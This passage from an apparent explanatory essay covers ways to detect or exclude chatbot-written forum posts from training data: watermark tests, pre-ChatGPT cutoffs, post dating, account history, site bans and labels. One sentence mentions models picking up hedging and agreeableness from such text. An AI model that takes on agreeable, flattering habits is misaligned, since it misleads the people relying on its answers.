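Four tokens, as in the SynthID-Text paper, allow far more combinations. Each one therefore appears less often in the training data, and the tester is less likely to check one that appeared there. Scoring more text would help, but it isn't clear by how much.

Forum text also enters mainly in pretraining, which Sander and colleagues didn't test. Watermarked posts would make up far less than 5% of pretraining data, although their total number could be much larger. Later training would weaken the trace further. When they fine-tuned a model a second time, on human-written conversations, the evidence weakened but didn't disappear, with the p-value rising from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

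If the test does work at that scale, it could cover models trained on private feeds such as Reddit's, which audits of web crawls miss, because it needs no access to the training data. A trace alone wouldn't show whether the text came from a forum, a business website or a rival's deliberate copying. But the signal was far stronger when Sander and colleagues tested a model with the same texts it had trained on. Anthropic could therefore collect Claude replies that people had posted on Reddit, along with similar unpublished ones, and test another company's model with both. A stronger trace from the posted replies would be good evidence that they were in the model's training data. Researchers would still have to measure hedging and agreeableness separately to find out whether the model had picked up those habits.

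### Using only text from before ChatGPT

The simplest way for a developer to avoid chatbot posts is to keep only posts from before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, which requires no detector or watermark key. A few automated accounts were already posting by then, but people wrote nearly everything else.

The drawback is that the text is now four years old. A home-repair forum that stops in 2022 has nothing about newer water heaters, current prices or later changes to building rules. A model can learn such facts from manuals and news articles, but these don't contain people's experience of using the products. The old text also misses changes in forum slang and manners.

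A developer can mix forum text from before and after ChatGPT's release. If half the text comes from before the release and 13% of the rest is AI-written, the overall AI share is 6.5%. That is slightly lower than the share left after filtering recent text with a detector that catches half of the AI-written posts, and there are no false positives. The earlier suggestion of using old threads to make up for missing objections should work fairly well, since ways of disagreeing go out of date more slowly than advice about products.

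The date has to be when someone wrote the post, not when a crawler copied it or when the thread began. Forums usually show a date beside each post, which makes them easier to sort than most web pages. But someone can replace an old answer with a chatbot's version and keep the original date. If the forum records edits, the developer can use the earlier version. A copy crawled before December 2022 is safer still, because nobody could have used ChatGPT to change it.

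### Account checks, bans and labels

Forums can also check who is posting, but a verified person can still paste in a chatbot's reply. An account's history may be more useful. In the subreddits that La Cava and colleagues studied, about 2% of active users posted all the comments their detector flagged. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a developer could remove much of the AI text by excluding a small share of accounts. Doing so would also discard whatever those people wrote themselves and miss AI text from people who use a chatbot only occasionally.

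Stack Overflow bans AI-written answers, and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, bans AI-written text in its discussions. In *Add flag for AI-generated articles*, Hacker News member levkk proposed a way to mark AI-written articles. A moderator replied by pointing to this ban, but said that enforcing it was a separate question. The moderator also planned to ask members for a reason when they flag a post, with AI writing as one of the options.

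Those reasons would be useful to a data team, but they would still be readers' guesses. In the same discussion, one member called another's comment "clearly ai-written", and its author denied it. A ban also gives people a reason to hide their use of a chatbot, so posts on a site with a ban aren't necessarily written by humans.

Like filters, bans may reduce chatbot tone more than they reduce the share of AI-written posts, because members are most likely to flag posts that sound like a chatbot. Bans could also push out human writers who sound that way.

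Other sites are trying labels. Axios reports that LinkedIn is testing a button for posts that seem like "AI slop" and that Substack has built in Pangram's detector. The AI Act requires some publishers to label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, but this would rarely cover forum posts on everyday topics such as water heaters.

A label helps with training only if it stays attached to the post. Text extraction would probably remove an "AI" badge from a crawled page along with the menus. A licensed feed can carry the label as a separate field, alongside the post's date and author. A forum that sells its data could therefore pass on the labels even if it never shows them to readers.
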